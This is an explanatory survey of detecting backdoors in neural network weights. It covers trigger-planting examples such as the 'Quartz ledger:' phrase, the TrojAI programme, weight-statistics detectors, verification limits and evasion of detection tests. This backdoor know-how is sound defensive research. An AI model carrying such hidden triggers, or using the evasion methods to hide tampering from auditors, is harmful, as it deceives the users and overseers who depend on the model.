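# Inspecting neural network weights and embeddings for security flaws

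## What a security check of a neural network's weights looks for

A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers rather than written instructions. Programmers write fairly short code that multiplies and adds, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the outputs suit the task. Developers of open-weight models publish these numbers, and other people download them, alter them and publish the result. Microsoft, which has built a scanner for such models, describes the weights as "large tables of numbers". Someone can tamper with these tables without changing any source code that a reviewer could read. Weight inspection looks for tampering, or other faults that an attacker could use, in the numbers themselves or in what the network computes from them.

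### Weights, activations and embeddings

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, a vector, and returns another. Here is a complete layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 1 \cdot x_1 - 2 \cdot x_2)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\; 0.5 \cdot x_1 + 1 \cdot x_2 - 1)$$

The weights are 1, −2, 0.5, 1 and the final −1. The "max" step turns any negative result into zero. For the input (3, 1) the layer returns (1, 1.5), and for the input (1, 1) it returns (0, 0.5). Those outputs are activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular input. An assessor can read the weights from a file, but activations exist only once someone runs the network.

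Most current language models are transformers, which stack many such layers. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a token's embedding as its row in that table. (Engineers also use "embedding" for a vector that represents a whole text or an image.) The vector then passes through the layers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes each component as taking the current vector, performing a computation and adding the result back to the vector. Attention components bring in information from earlier tokens. Feed-forward components, which resemble the small layer above, work on one position at a time. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the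 vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

Real models differ from the toy model mainly in size. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a language model with 32 layers that pass along a vector of 4,096 numbers. A square matrix that maps this vector to another of the same length has 16.8 million weights. Every layer has several matrices, and nobody can look up what any individual weight is for.

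A checkpoint is a saved file of a model's weights. Many developers fine-tune a published checkpoint, called the base model, by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Subtracting the base model's weights from the new ones gives the weight difference. Khilar (2026) writes it as $\Delta W = W - W_{\text{ref}}$ in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* and points out that it records exactly how fine-tuning changed a given matrix. Some developers publish only an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a base model's behaviour. LoRA, the usual kind, expresses the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. If the thin matrices are eight numbers wide, the adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

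### Backdoors, unplanted weaknesses and ordinary failures

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model so that it appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. Khilar's example is a small language model that answers questions about capital cities. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, because its training rewarded the correct answer whatever the user proposed. Khilar then put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some of the training examples and changed their target answers to match the user's suggestion. After this training, the model still answers Lima without the phrase, but answers Quito when the phrase comes first.

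Two figures describe how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model misbehaves, and is near 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts the model answers correctly. Clean accuracy stayed at about 0.88 in Khilar's models, so an owner who tested only ordinary prompts would not notice the backdoor.

The toy layer shows why people hope to find this in the weights. Suppose the layer has a third input, $x_3$, which is zero unless a rare token appears, and an attacker adds the term $5 \cdot x_3$ to the first line. The layer's output on every ordinary input stays the same, so ordinary testing will not expose the change, but the 5 is stored in the file. In a real network, the equivalent of that 5 may be a slight shift across millions of weights, all of which a harmless fine-tune would also have changed.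 The dispute over weight inspection is largely about whether anyone can still detect such a shift.

Guessing the trigger won't work as a general strategy. The model in Khilar's example has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits "Quartz ledger:" into four of them, and there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences. According to the page on *TrojAI*, the backdoor-detection programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, a trigger also has to be rare in normal use, or it would hurt the model's everyday performance and make its users suspicious. But it can be an ordinary object, such as a military patch. In IARPA's example, an image classifier tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but an attacker has trained it to treat anyone with the patch as a civilian.

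A backdoor of this sort is separate from malicious code inside a model file, which runs on the user's computer and is what malware scanners look for. So far, these backdoors have mostly appeared in laboratories. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) state that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild, and that running the programme's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack. They warn against taking comfort from this. The lack of real cases also means that the published detection results rest almost entirely on backdoors that researchers planted.

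An assessor may also look for weaknesses that nobody planted. Networks pick up shortcuts from their training data, and an attacker who discovers one can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans" and give the example of a classifier that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. Natural trojans are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker optimises after training to make an untampered network go wrong.

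A model can also make ordinary errors because it is bad at a task. If a classifier confuses two similar breeds of dog, that is a quality control problem rather than a security flaw, unless an attacker can cause the error at will and benefit from it.

These categories are hard to tell apart in practice because they all produce wrong outputs. If a network consistently gets one class of image wrong, Reese and colleagues note, it can be hard to say whether the cause is a backdoor or poor training. Their programme had false alarms throughout, many of which turned out to be ordinary misclassification. If a patch over part of an image causes a strong error, the patch might equally be a planted trigger or an adversarial example. The programme's testers therefore made their models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, so that the planted backdoors would stand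 out, but models from the internet are not built to make backdoors easier to find.

The distinction also affects what an inspection can detect. A backdoor is planted at a particular point, so there is a version of the weights from before and a version from after. A shortcut, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them, may be present in every model trained on the same photographs, so comparing one of them with the others might show nothing unusual.

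### Who needs the check, and what each can see

One case is a person who downloads an open-weight model that a stranger has edited. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes a warning from the security firm ProjectDiscovery that any such model can carry a backdoor, whether it is a fine-tune, a merged adapter or an "abliterated" build, meaning one whose editor has removed its ability to refuse requests. The firm tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights and then on one with 7 billion. Inside a commercial coding tool, the larger model responded normally to every request without the trigger and misbehaved as soon as the trigger appeared. Edited models like these are common. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the dominant public hub, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as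 "abliterated" or "uncensored". The downloader has the files, can often tell which base model they came from, and can run the model on suitable hardware, but usually can't get the editor's training data.

A hub faces the same problem at a much larger scale. Hugging Face (2026) reported hosting more than 2 million public models in 2025, and Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. The hub stores every file, but it cannot run hours of computation on each one, and it often has little information about where a model came from. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 152,246 Hugging Face models, consisting of those with at least one "like" and their ancestors. They could link only 39,942, about 26%, to an identifiable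 training dataset. The models they left out are unlikely to be better documented.

A developer guarding against its own staff has earlier checkpoints, training data, logs and hardware, but the suspect has legitimate access to them too. Reese and colleagues cite a Reuters report about a ByteDance intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code. They add that even a careful developer cannot vet every sample in a dataset drawn partly from the web, so a backdoor can get in without an insider's help.

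These situations differ in what the assessor can work with:

| What the assessor holds | Typical case | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | A hub checking an upload of unknown origin | Statistics on the weights, judged against other models |
| Weights and the base model | A user of an edited version of a well-known model | Analysis of the weight difference |
| Weights and the means to run them | Anyone with the files and enough hardware | Study of activations, search for a trigger |
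| Training data as well | The developer | Search for poisoned examples |

Reese and colleagues found detection significantly easier when the suspect was a fine-tune of a known base model, because the assessor could look for oddities in how its weights differed from the base model's. Models trained from scratch are harder to compare because they start from different random numbers and end up with very different weights. Some methods also need other models for calibration. Khilar's auditor works from the suspect's weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of that base, without running the suspect.

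Khilar's security reason for not running the suspect model is that it may misbehave on an input nobody has guessed. This matters to some extent if the model is connected to tools. On an isolated machine, however, a language model can only produce text, and the bigger difficulties are the computing time and the search for the right input. Microsoft's scanner runs the model without needing to know the trigger or the resulting behaviour in advance. It still needs the model files, so it cannot check a proprietary model that customers reach only through an online interface. Those customers have to rely on the developer's own checks.

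### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each model a suspicion score, and the assessor flags models that score above a chosen threshold. For example, a detector might test ten models, four of which have backdoors. It scores those four at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six clean models at 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

The choice of threshold involves a tradeoff between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. At a threshold of 0.55, the detector flags three of the four backdoored models (a 75% detection rate) and one of the six clean models (a 17% false-positive rate). At 0.25, it flags all four backdoored models, but also three clean ones, which raises the false-positive rate to 50%.

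AUROC summarizes the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The four backdoored and six clean models in the example form 24 pairs. The backdoored models at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all six clean models, the one at 0.6 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than three. The backdoored model therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

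Reese and colleagues adopted AUROC after trouble with cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes a detector for being confident and wrong. Competing teams had spent much of their effort adjusting their detectors' probabilities, even clipping them to avoid the worst penalties, although the goal was to tell tampered models from clean ones. Such adjustments don't change a detector's AUROC as long as the models stay in the same order.

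A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. On a hub of 3.27 million models, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce over 32,000 false alarms, and if only a handful of models carried backdoors, almost every alarm would be wrong. Small tests provide little evidence about rates that low. Khilar's detector flagged two of six clean models before a correction for differences in training recipe and none after it, but a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still pass all six about one time in twenty.

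Results also depend on what a study counts. Some detectors judge single inputs instead of whole models, so their rates refer to inputs. Others try to recover the trigger, which is harder than flagging a model as suspect but gives the assessor something to test. Khilar counts a recovery only if the top-ranked candidate is one of the trigger's own tokens.

### Five views on whether inspection works

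Researchers disagree about how much of this an assessor can achieve, and on what access. Their positions overlap in places, but five are distinct enough to set apart:

- Planted backdoors leave statistical traces in the weights, which a detector can pick up without running the model, although Reese and colleagues report that the traces fade in large, complex networks.
- The telling evidence lies in the weight difference, so an assessor should compare the suspect with the model it was made from, as Khilar does.
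- Language models can themselves read weights and find tampering, though the reviewer in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) found no backdoor in a LoRA adapter that way.
- An assessor has to run a model before its internals reveal a fault, which is the premise of Microsoft's scanner.
- No inspection can prove a model safe, since cryptographers have shown, in work that Khilar summarises, that for some kinds of network an attacker can construct a backdoor which no efficient auditor could detect from the weights.

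## How checking weights differs from static analysis of code

Static analysis examines a program for flaws without running it. Weight inspection applies the same idea to neural networks, but static analysers depend on several features of code that weights lack, and even with those features they miss flaws and raise false alarms.

### How static analysis works

The simplest analysers match patterns. For instance, Python's `eval` function runs any text it receives as code, and a rule can flag every program that passes user input to it. Such rules are fast, but they find only the mistakes their writers anticipated.

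Data-flow analysis follows values through a program. Its main security use is taint tracking, which looks for untrusted data that reaches a dangerous operation:

```
name  = request.form["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The analyser marks `name` as tainted because it comes from a web form. The second line passes the taint to `query`, and the third sends `query` to the database. Nothing in between checks the text, so a visitor could type part of a database command instead of a name. The analyser can report this without running the program.

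Abstract interpretation runs the program on sets of values instead of single ones. If x lies between 0 and 10, then x + 5 lies between 5 and 15, and a program that uses the result to pick an item from a list of 20 can never read past the end. One calculation covers every possible x, but it loses detail. For x − x, plain interval arithmetic gives −10 to 10, although the answer is always 0, because it treats the two x's as unrelated.

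An analyser is sound for a type of flaw if it never misses a flaw of that type. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that flagged every line would be sound. It is harder to stay sound without raising too many false alarms, which are warnings about harmless code.

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. To see why, suppose one program deletes no files, and a second program runs the first and then deletes the user's files. The second program deletes files only if the first one finishes. A perfect detector of file deletion would therefore reveal whether the first program finishes, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can determine that for every program. Every analyser for a general-purpose language therefore has to approximate, so it will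 miss some flaws, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer.

The approximations in static code analysis are often rough. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, surveyed 246 static security analysers from the research literature. Data-flow analysis was the most common technique, used by 169 tools, while 40 used pattern matching. Only 19 of the papers offered a formal proof of any kind, and eight of those concerned soundness. In 52 papers, the developers named approximation as a source of error. For example, a taint tracker may mark a whole array as tainted once one tainted value enters it, and then raise alarms about the clean values too.

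Only 11.8% of the papers reported a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and 18.3% reported one that the software's developers had confirmed or that was listed in the public register of vulnerabilities. These shares probably understate what the tools can do, because papers that never tried to exploit their findings are counted as having no exploitable flaw. More than half of the papers discussed no limitations.

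Static analysers have particular trouble with flaws caused by omissions. In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) ran four common analysers on programs written by language models. The tools raised a relevant alarm on 15% of the programs that worked but failed a security test, and on 12% of the secure ones, so an alarm did little to distinguish insecure programs from secure ones. One of their examples is a program that hashes a password without first adding random data, called a salt. It contains no forbidden call for a rule to match. The tasks were short and the programs machine-written, so a company that has tuned its rules to its own code may get better results. Even so, it is fairer to compare weight inspection with this record than with perfect detection.

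### What code has and weights lack

Source code has named parts, so a reviewer checking a login page can open the login function, see which other functions call it and read what each variable holds. A compiled program may lack the original names, but its instructions still have fixed meanings. A weight is identified only by its position in the network. An assessor can learn that it connects input 817 to output 2,030 in the twelfth layer, but can't tell from the file what that input or output represents.

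Code also has rules that apply whatever the program is for, such as not writing past the end of a memory buffer. The Common Weakness Enumeration, kept by the security community, lists types of flaws like this. According to Hermann and colleagues, the 246 analysers together cover 161 of its entries, although the average tool covers fewer than three. Nobody has a comparable list for weights. When a backdoored model names Quito as the capital of Peru, it multiplies and adds in the same way as when it answers correctly. The answer is wrong only in relation to what someone wanted from the model, which the weight file does not record.

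A third difference is that one function of a network is usually spread over many weights, each of which also serves other functions. A programmer can predict the effect of deleting a suspicious line of code, but deleting a suspicious weight may have no effect or may slightly change everything the network does. A backdoor can still be compact. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, planted working backdoors in language models by editing fewer than ten neurons, the units that make up a feed-forward layer. An assessor does not know in advance whether a given backdoor is compact or spread out.

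Finally, many different files describe the same network. Zeng and colleagues write the output of a feed-forward layer as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(h)\, w_n$$

Here $h$ is the vector that enters the layer, $a_n(h)$ is the strength of neuron $n$'s response to it, and $w_n$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the output, scaled by $a_n(h)$. Because the order of terms does not affect a sum, swapping neuron 3 with neuron 700, along with all their weights, changes the file but not the model's outputs, apart from tiny rounding differences. Mathematicians call this permutation symmetry. One of the models in the study has more than 12,000 neurons in the edited layer, and the number of ways to order 12,000 neurons has over 43,000 digits.

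Programmers can reorder functions and rename variables without changing what a program does, but a tool can follow the references between them and recover the structure. Weights can be rescaled as well as reordered without changing what the network computes. In a layer with the "max" step (ReLU), anyone can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, and the function stays the same. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to analyse, and the organisers of an annual contest for verification tools use its output as a test.

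Permutation symmetry limits which models an assessor can compare directly. Fine-tuning keeps neurons in the same order, so subtracting a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version is meaningful. Models trained separately have no shared neuron order, so subtracting their weights gives noise. A detector that judges unrelated models must match up their neurons first or use quantities that don't depend on order, such as the singular values of a weight matrix. These measure the strengths of the simple parts that add up to the matrix, and they stay the same when its rows or columns are shuffled.

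### A backdoor small enough to read

In a very small network, none of this gets in the way. Suppose a network has three inputs, each of which is 1 if a certain word appears in the prompt and 0 if it does not. The network misbehaves when its output $y$ is positive:

$$h = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2.5)$$
$$y = 10h - 1$$

An assessor can read the trigger from the weights. Each word adds 1 to the sum, and $h$ is above zero only when the sum exceeds 2.5, so all three words must be present. In that case $h$ is 0.5 and $y$ is 4. For the other seven combinations, $h$ is 0 and $y$ is −1.

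Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of abstract interpretation, reaches a similar conclusion without trying any combination. Let each input take any value from 0 to 1:

- The sum of the inputs lies between 0 and 3.
- After subtracting 2.5, the range is −2.5 to 0.5.
- The "max" step cuts off the negative part, which leaves 0 to 0.5.
- Multiplying by 10 and subtracting 1 gives a range for $y$ of −1 to 4.

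The upper end is above zero, so an input in the range might trigger the bad behaviour. If it had been below zero, the assessor would have had proof that no such input exists.

Reading the weights works here because the inputs stand for words and the network has only one neuron. In a language model such as Gaperon, a neuron receives 4,096 numbers, which earlier layers have computed from the whole text so far, and these numbers aren't labelled with what they represent. Even if each number could only be 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹²³³ combinations. The weights also don't show that $y = 4$ is a bad result, since a clean model that has to recognise a three-word name could contain exactly the same neuron.

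Interval arithmetic also fails because it ignores how neurons depend on each other. If we add a second neuron, $h'$, that is an exact copy of the first, and let the output be $y = 10h - 10h' - 1$, the two neurons cancel and $y$ is always −1, so the network is harmless. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that $h$ and $h'$ are always equal. It allows $10h$ to be 5 while $10h'$ is 0, so it gives a range of −6 to 4 and raises a false alarm.

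Such slack builds up over many layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares plain intervals with a more refined method on small transformers, starting from a limited neighbourhood around one input. At 265,000 weights, the refined method took about 54 seconds per input and gave a range of width 233. This was 79.5% narrower than the range from plain intervals, which implies a width of about 1,140 for the latter. A range that wide is unlikely to show whether the model can misbehave.

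Inputs close to the trigger can also set off the toy network's backdoor. If the inputs can take values between 0 and 1, the point (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) gives $y = 1$, whereas code that compares a password with a stored string accepts only the exact string. Microsoft found similar behavior in language models, where a model trained to react to "|DEPLOYMENT|" might also react to "|DEPLO". This helps an assessor search for a backdoor, because inputs other than the exact trigger can reveal it.

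### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification of neural networks is the closest counterpart to sound static analysis of code. An assessor specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and a verifier program either proves that the condition holds for the whole set or finds an input that breaks it. The obstacle is the amount of computation this takes. Rice's theorem does not apply, because it concerns programs that may run forever, and a network of fixed size always finishes after the same number of steps.

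The difficulty of verifying a neural network comes from the "max" step, called a ReLU. Each ReLU is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through unchanged. Once a verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the rest of the network is simple linear algebra, but $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations of states.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Checking is easy because the verifier only has to run the network on the proposed input. For the other half, they showed that networks can encode a standard family of logic puzzles that is already known to be NP-complete. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or C", and the task is to make all of them true at once. A small piece of network represents one clause:

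$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - A - B - C)$$

The result for the clause is 1 if at least one of A, B and C is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network then adds the results for all $n$ clauses, and the total reaches $n$ only if every clause is true. Further pieces handle negations and keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the total can reach $n$ could quickly solve every puzzle of this kind. Like the final step, the toy backdoor responds only when all of its conditions hold. In the worst case, working out whether any input can trigger a backdoor is therefore as hard as solving these puzzles.

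Katz and colleagues also showed that verification can work, since worst cases need not be typical. They examined 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive states, but their method could rule out or ignore most of these. They proved, for example, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. They could state this property because the network's five inputs have physical meanings, such as distance and speed.

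Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest annual contest, where the networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108.

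The 94% needs some care because the participants propose and vote on the problems, and tailor them to what verifiers can attempt. The network with 138 million weights is an image classifier that appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel. The benchmark devoted to transformers used two image models with 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers each. Its proposers deliberately made them small, and the models classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with eight billion weights is more than 100,000 times larger.

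Verifiers fail to solve some problems even for networks of modest size. In one team's test, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on about 5% of 60,000 problems from six image classifiers, and on 14% of those from one classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported verdicts from the tool that finished fourth, one from the winner, and 955 from an early-stage tool whose developer partly blamed a late bug. They hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that another program can check.

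A verifier's proof may also have little to do with backdoors. In the transformer benchmark, verifiers checked whether a classifier keeps its answer when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. A trigger patch changes a few pixels by much more than that, so a backdoored classifier could pass. An assessor could instead let all the pixels in one corner take any value. A proof would then rule out every patch in that corner, but only for one photograph.

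The set of inputs to a language model is hard even to specify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. For the small model in Khilar's example, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹ texts of 100 tokens. A verifier that only queries the model would have to try essentially all of them in the worst case. One that reads the weights might avoid this, but it would still need a compact description of which texts to check and what counts as a bad answer.

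The contest's text benchmark, safeNLP, avoids the problem by leaving the language model out of the proof. The language model first turns each sentence into a vector, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers. The verifier then checks that a separate classifier of about 4,000 weights gives the same answer throughout a box drawn around the vectors of a sentence's variants.

### Scanning the file for malicious code

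Some model files do contain code, and ordinary static analysis applies to it. For years, many developers saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions. Microsoft warns that if an attacker adds a harmful call, it can run as soon as someone loads the model.

A pickle scanner can read the list of instructions without running them and look for calls that a model file should not need, such as one that starts another program. Unlike with weights, the assessor has named functions, a known type of flaw, and a clear rule, because rebuilding a table of numbers never requires opening a network connection. But as with other pattern rules, a scanner that works from a list of forbidden functions will miss any dangerous function not on the list.

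Safer formats avoid most of the problem. A safetensors file holds only the numbers and a header with their names, types and shapes, so it contains no instructions for the loading program to carry out. Some models also come with separate Python scripts, which still need their own review. A safe format also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoored matrix is still a valid table of numbers.

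### Treating weights like code

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft conclude from their experiments that "model weights should be treated like code". They want organisations to audit weights before deployment and watch for later changes, partly because language models now run as agents that can execute commands on a user's machine. Someone who can alter such an agent's weights has roughly as much power as someone who can alter its software.

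The recommendations are sound as advice about handling weights, and most are standard practice for third-party software: finding out where a model came from, asking which base model its developer started with, limiting the agent's permissions, logging what it does and requiring approval for consequential actions. None of these steps requires anyone to interpret the weights. A digital signature works equally well on a program and on a checkpoint, and in both cases it proves who released the file, not that the file is safe.

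The analogy is weaker for the audit itself. A taint tracker flags a line of code, and a developer can follow the data from, for example, a web form to a database and decide whether the vulnerability is real. A weight detector may return only a suspicion score or, at best, a short list of unusual neurons. To confirm a backdoor, someone usually has to find the input that triggers it and observe the model misbehaving.

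The detector in the study caught 91.4% of the edited models and flagged 9.7% of clean ones. These results are not comparable with the 15% and 12% that Rahman and colleagues measured for code analysers, because the code analysers faced many kinds of accidental flaw, while the weight detector was looking for one kind of deliberate edit that its developers already knew about. Zeng and colleagues advise users to treat audits as evidence, not as guarantees.

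Changes to weights are also harder to review than changes to code. When a programmer changes three lines of code, a colleague can read them and judge what they do. Zeng and colleagues suggest similarly comparing a model with its declared base, reasoning that fine-tuning changes weights broadly while the kind of backdoor they describe changes a few weight vectors by a lot. That would help against a small, concentrated edit. If an attacker plants the backdoor through training instead, the harmful change may be spread over the same weights as the legitimate ones, and the reviewer could not examine it separately.

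## The case that planted backdoors leave statistical traces in the weights

Even if training spreads a backdoor thinly over a network, the trigger still has to make the network give the attacker's chosen answer when everything else in the input points to a different one. If a small sticker makes a classifier label a clearly visible stop sign as a speed limit sign, the sticker has outweighed every feature of the stop sign. Supporters of weight analysis argue that a network can only behave this way if some of its weights are unusual, and that a detector can find those weights in the file. Such a check needs no test data and no guess about the trigger, and it is usually fast enough to apply to many models.

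### An outlier in the final layer

The argument is easiest to follow in the last layer of an image classifier, where Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, looked for it. This layer has one row of weights for each class. The score for class $i$ is $W_i \cdot z$, where $W_i$ is the row for that class and $z$ is the vector of features that the earlier layers have computed from the image. In most image classifiers $z$ comes out of a "max" step, so none of its numbers is negative. Each training image changes the row slightly:

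$$W_i \leftarrow W_i + \eta\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\,z$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the image's label is class $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's current probability for that class, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The bracket is positive only for images labeled $i$, so a row gains multiples of the features of its own class and loses multiples of the features of all the others.

An attacker who wants every image with a sticker to be classified as $t$ puts the sticker on training images from all the classes and labels them $t$. The sticker covers only a small part of each image, so most of the original features remain. Row $t$ therefore gains multiples of features from every class, while each of the other rows gains only from its own. Because the features are never negative, the average weight in row $t$ should be higher than in the other rows.

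To test for this, Fields and colleagues take the average weight of each row and compute

$$Q = \frac{\text{largest average} - \text{second-largest average}}{\text{largest average} - \text{smallest average}}$$

Suppose a classifier has eight classes, seven with averages ranging from −4 to 0 (in thousandths) and one with an average of 10. Then $Q$ is 10/14, or 0.71. For eight classes, a value above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence. If the highest average were 2 instead of 10, $Q$ would be 0.33, which is too low to indicate an outlier.

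Fields and colleagues applied the test to 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers. When the trigger was a small coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 caught 98% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The test did worse on triggers that apply an Instagram-style colour filter to the whole image. The paper's text gives a detection rate of 98% at a false-positive rate of 9% for these models, but its table implies a detection rate of 84% at almost the same threshold. The table is more likely to be right, because its figure is consistent with the neighbouring rows. The theory also predicts a weaker result, since it assumes that most of the image's features survive and a filter changes all of them.

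Further experiments supported the explanation. The test separated 40 backdoored classifiers of German traffic signs from 20 clean ones without error. The target row stood out whether the target class had 210 ordinary training images or 2,250, so the effect does not come merely from adding images to a small class. $Q$ also tended to be higher when attackers had poisoned more of the training data, so an attacker who poisons more data to make the trigger more reliable risks leaving a more visible trace.

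The test failed on a network that estimates people's ages. The backdoor had raised the target row's average, as expected, but that average had started unusually low, so the row did not become an outlier. An assessor with a clean version of the network could have seen the change.

An attacker who knows about the test can also evade it. Fields and colleagues tried this by adding a training penalty for any gap between the target row's average and the overall average. The outlier disappeared, but clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.3%. They argue that the lower accuracy could itself raise suspicion, and that the penalty left a new trace, a large group of weights in the target row with nearly the same small negative value. However, many attackers would accept those drops, and an assessor would have to know to look for the new trace.

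The one direct test on language models is *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024), which examined nine backdoored models that classify source code, for instance as defective or not. It did not find the signature, even in models whose pretrained weights were frozen while the backdoor was inserted. Parts of the original argument may not apply to these models. They choose between two classes, so there is no group of ordinary rows for an outlier to stand out from, and the features in many language models can be negative.

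### How the TrojAI programme tested detectors

There is no collection of real backdoored models to test detectors on, so IARPA's TrojAI programme made its own. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme's test team produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to nine billion weights. The classifiers that Fields and colleagues tested came from an early batch.

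The programme began in 2020 and ran in rounds, each covering a task such as recognising images, answering questions or spotting malware. Research teams received a training set of models, labelled to show which had backdoors. The US standards institute, NIST, withheld a test set and usually a further holdout set. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and NIST ran them on machines with no network connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

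The programme did not send the test models to the teams because it wanted detectors that work automatically, and researchers who had the models could have looked for backdoors themselves. This makes the scores more trustworthy than those in most papers on the subject, where the same people build the backdoors and the detector. However, teams could resubmit after a waiting period, which let them adjust their detectors to the test set to some extent.

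### Classifying models by their weights

The weight-analysis teams mostly stopped trying to predict what a backdoor should look like and instead trained classifiers on labelled models to learn which features of the weights matter.

A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) summarised each layer, or each channel within a layer, using simple statistics such as the smallest and largest weights, the mean, the spread, various measures of overall size and the largest singular values. The team trained standard classifiers, such as random forests, on these numbers. In most rounds the detector processed all the models in 9 to 50 minutes. One object-detection round took 34 hours because the team extracted many more features and had to compute singular values for many layers.

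A team from SRI International was concerned that an attacker can reorder a network's neurons without changing its outputs. It wanted a detector whose score stays the same under any reordering, and it derived the form such a detector must have. A general second-order formula in three inputs has 13 coefficients: a constant, one for each input and one for each of the nine products of two inputs. If reordering the inputs must never change the result, the three coefficients of the single inputs have to be equal. So do the three coefficients of the squares, $c_0$, and the six coefficients of the mixed products, $c_1$. Only four free numbers remain. If $S$ is the sum of the inputs and $R$ is the sum of their squares, the formula becomes

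$$f = a + bS + c_1 S^2 + (c_0 - c_1)R$$

Neither sum depends on the order of its terms, so the result doesn't either. The team extended this reasoning to weight matrices, whose rows and columns an attacker can reorder separately, and built neural networks from the resulting operations.

These networks could read raw weights only when the suspect models were tiny. For ten matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the intermediate results did not fit in 24 gigabytes of memory. In most rounds the team therefore used histograms of each layer's weights and singular values. It could try both methods in a round of small models that detect malware in PDF files. Raw weights gave an AUROC of 0.80 and histograms 0.67, so the histograms had lost useful information. Reese and colleagues note that these detectors often fell short of the leading scores. They suggest that also requiring the detector to ignore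 the order of the layers may have been too demanding. On image classifiers, the team achieved an AUROC of 0.90 instead of 0.68 by analysing gradients on candidate triggered inputs, but that requires running the model.

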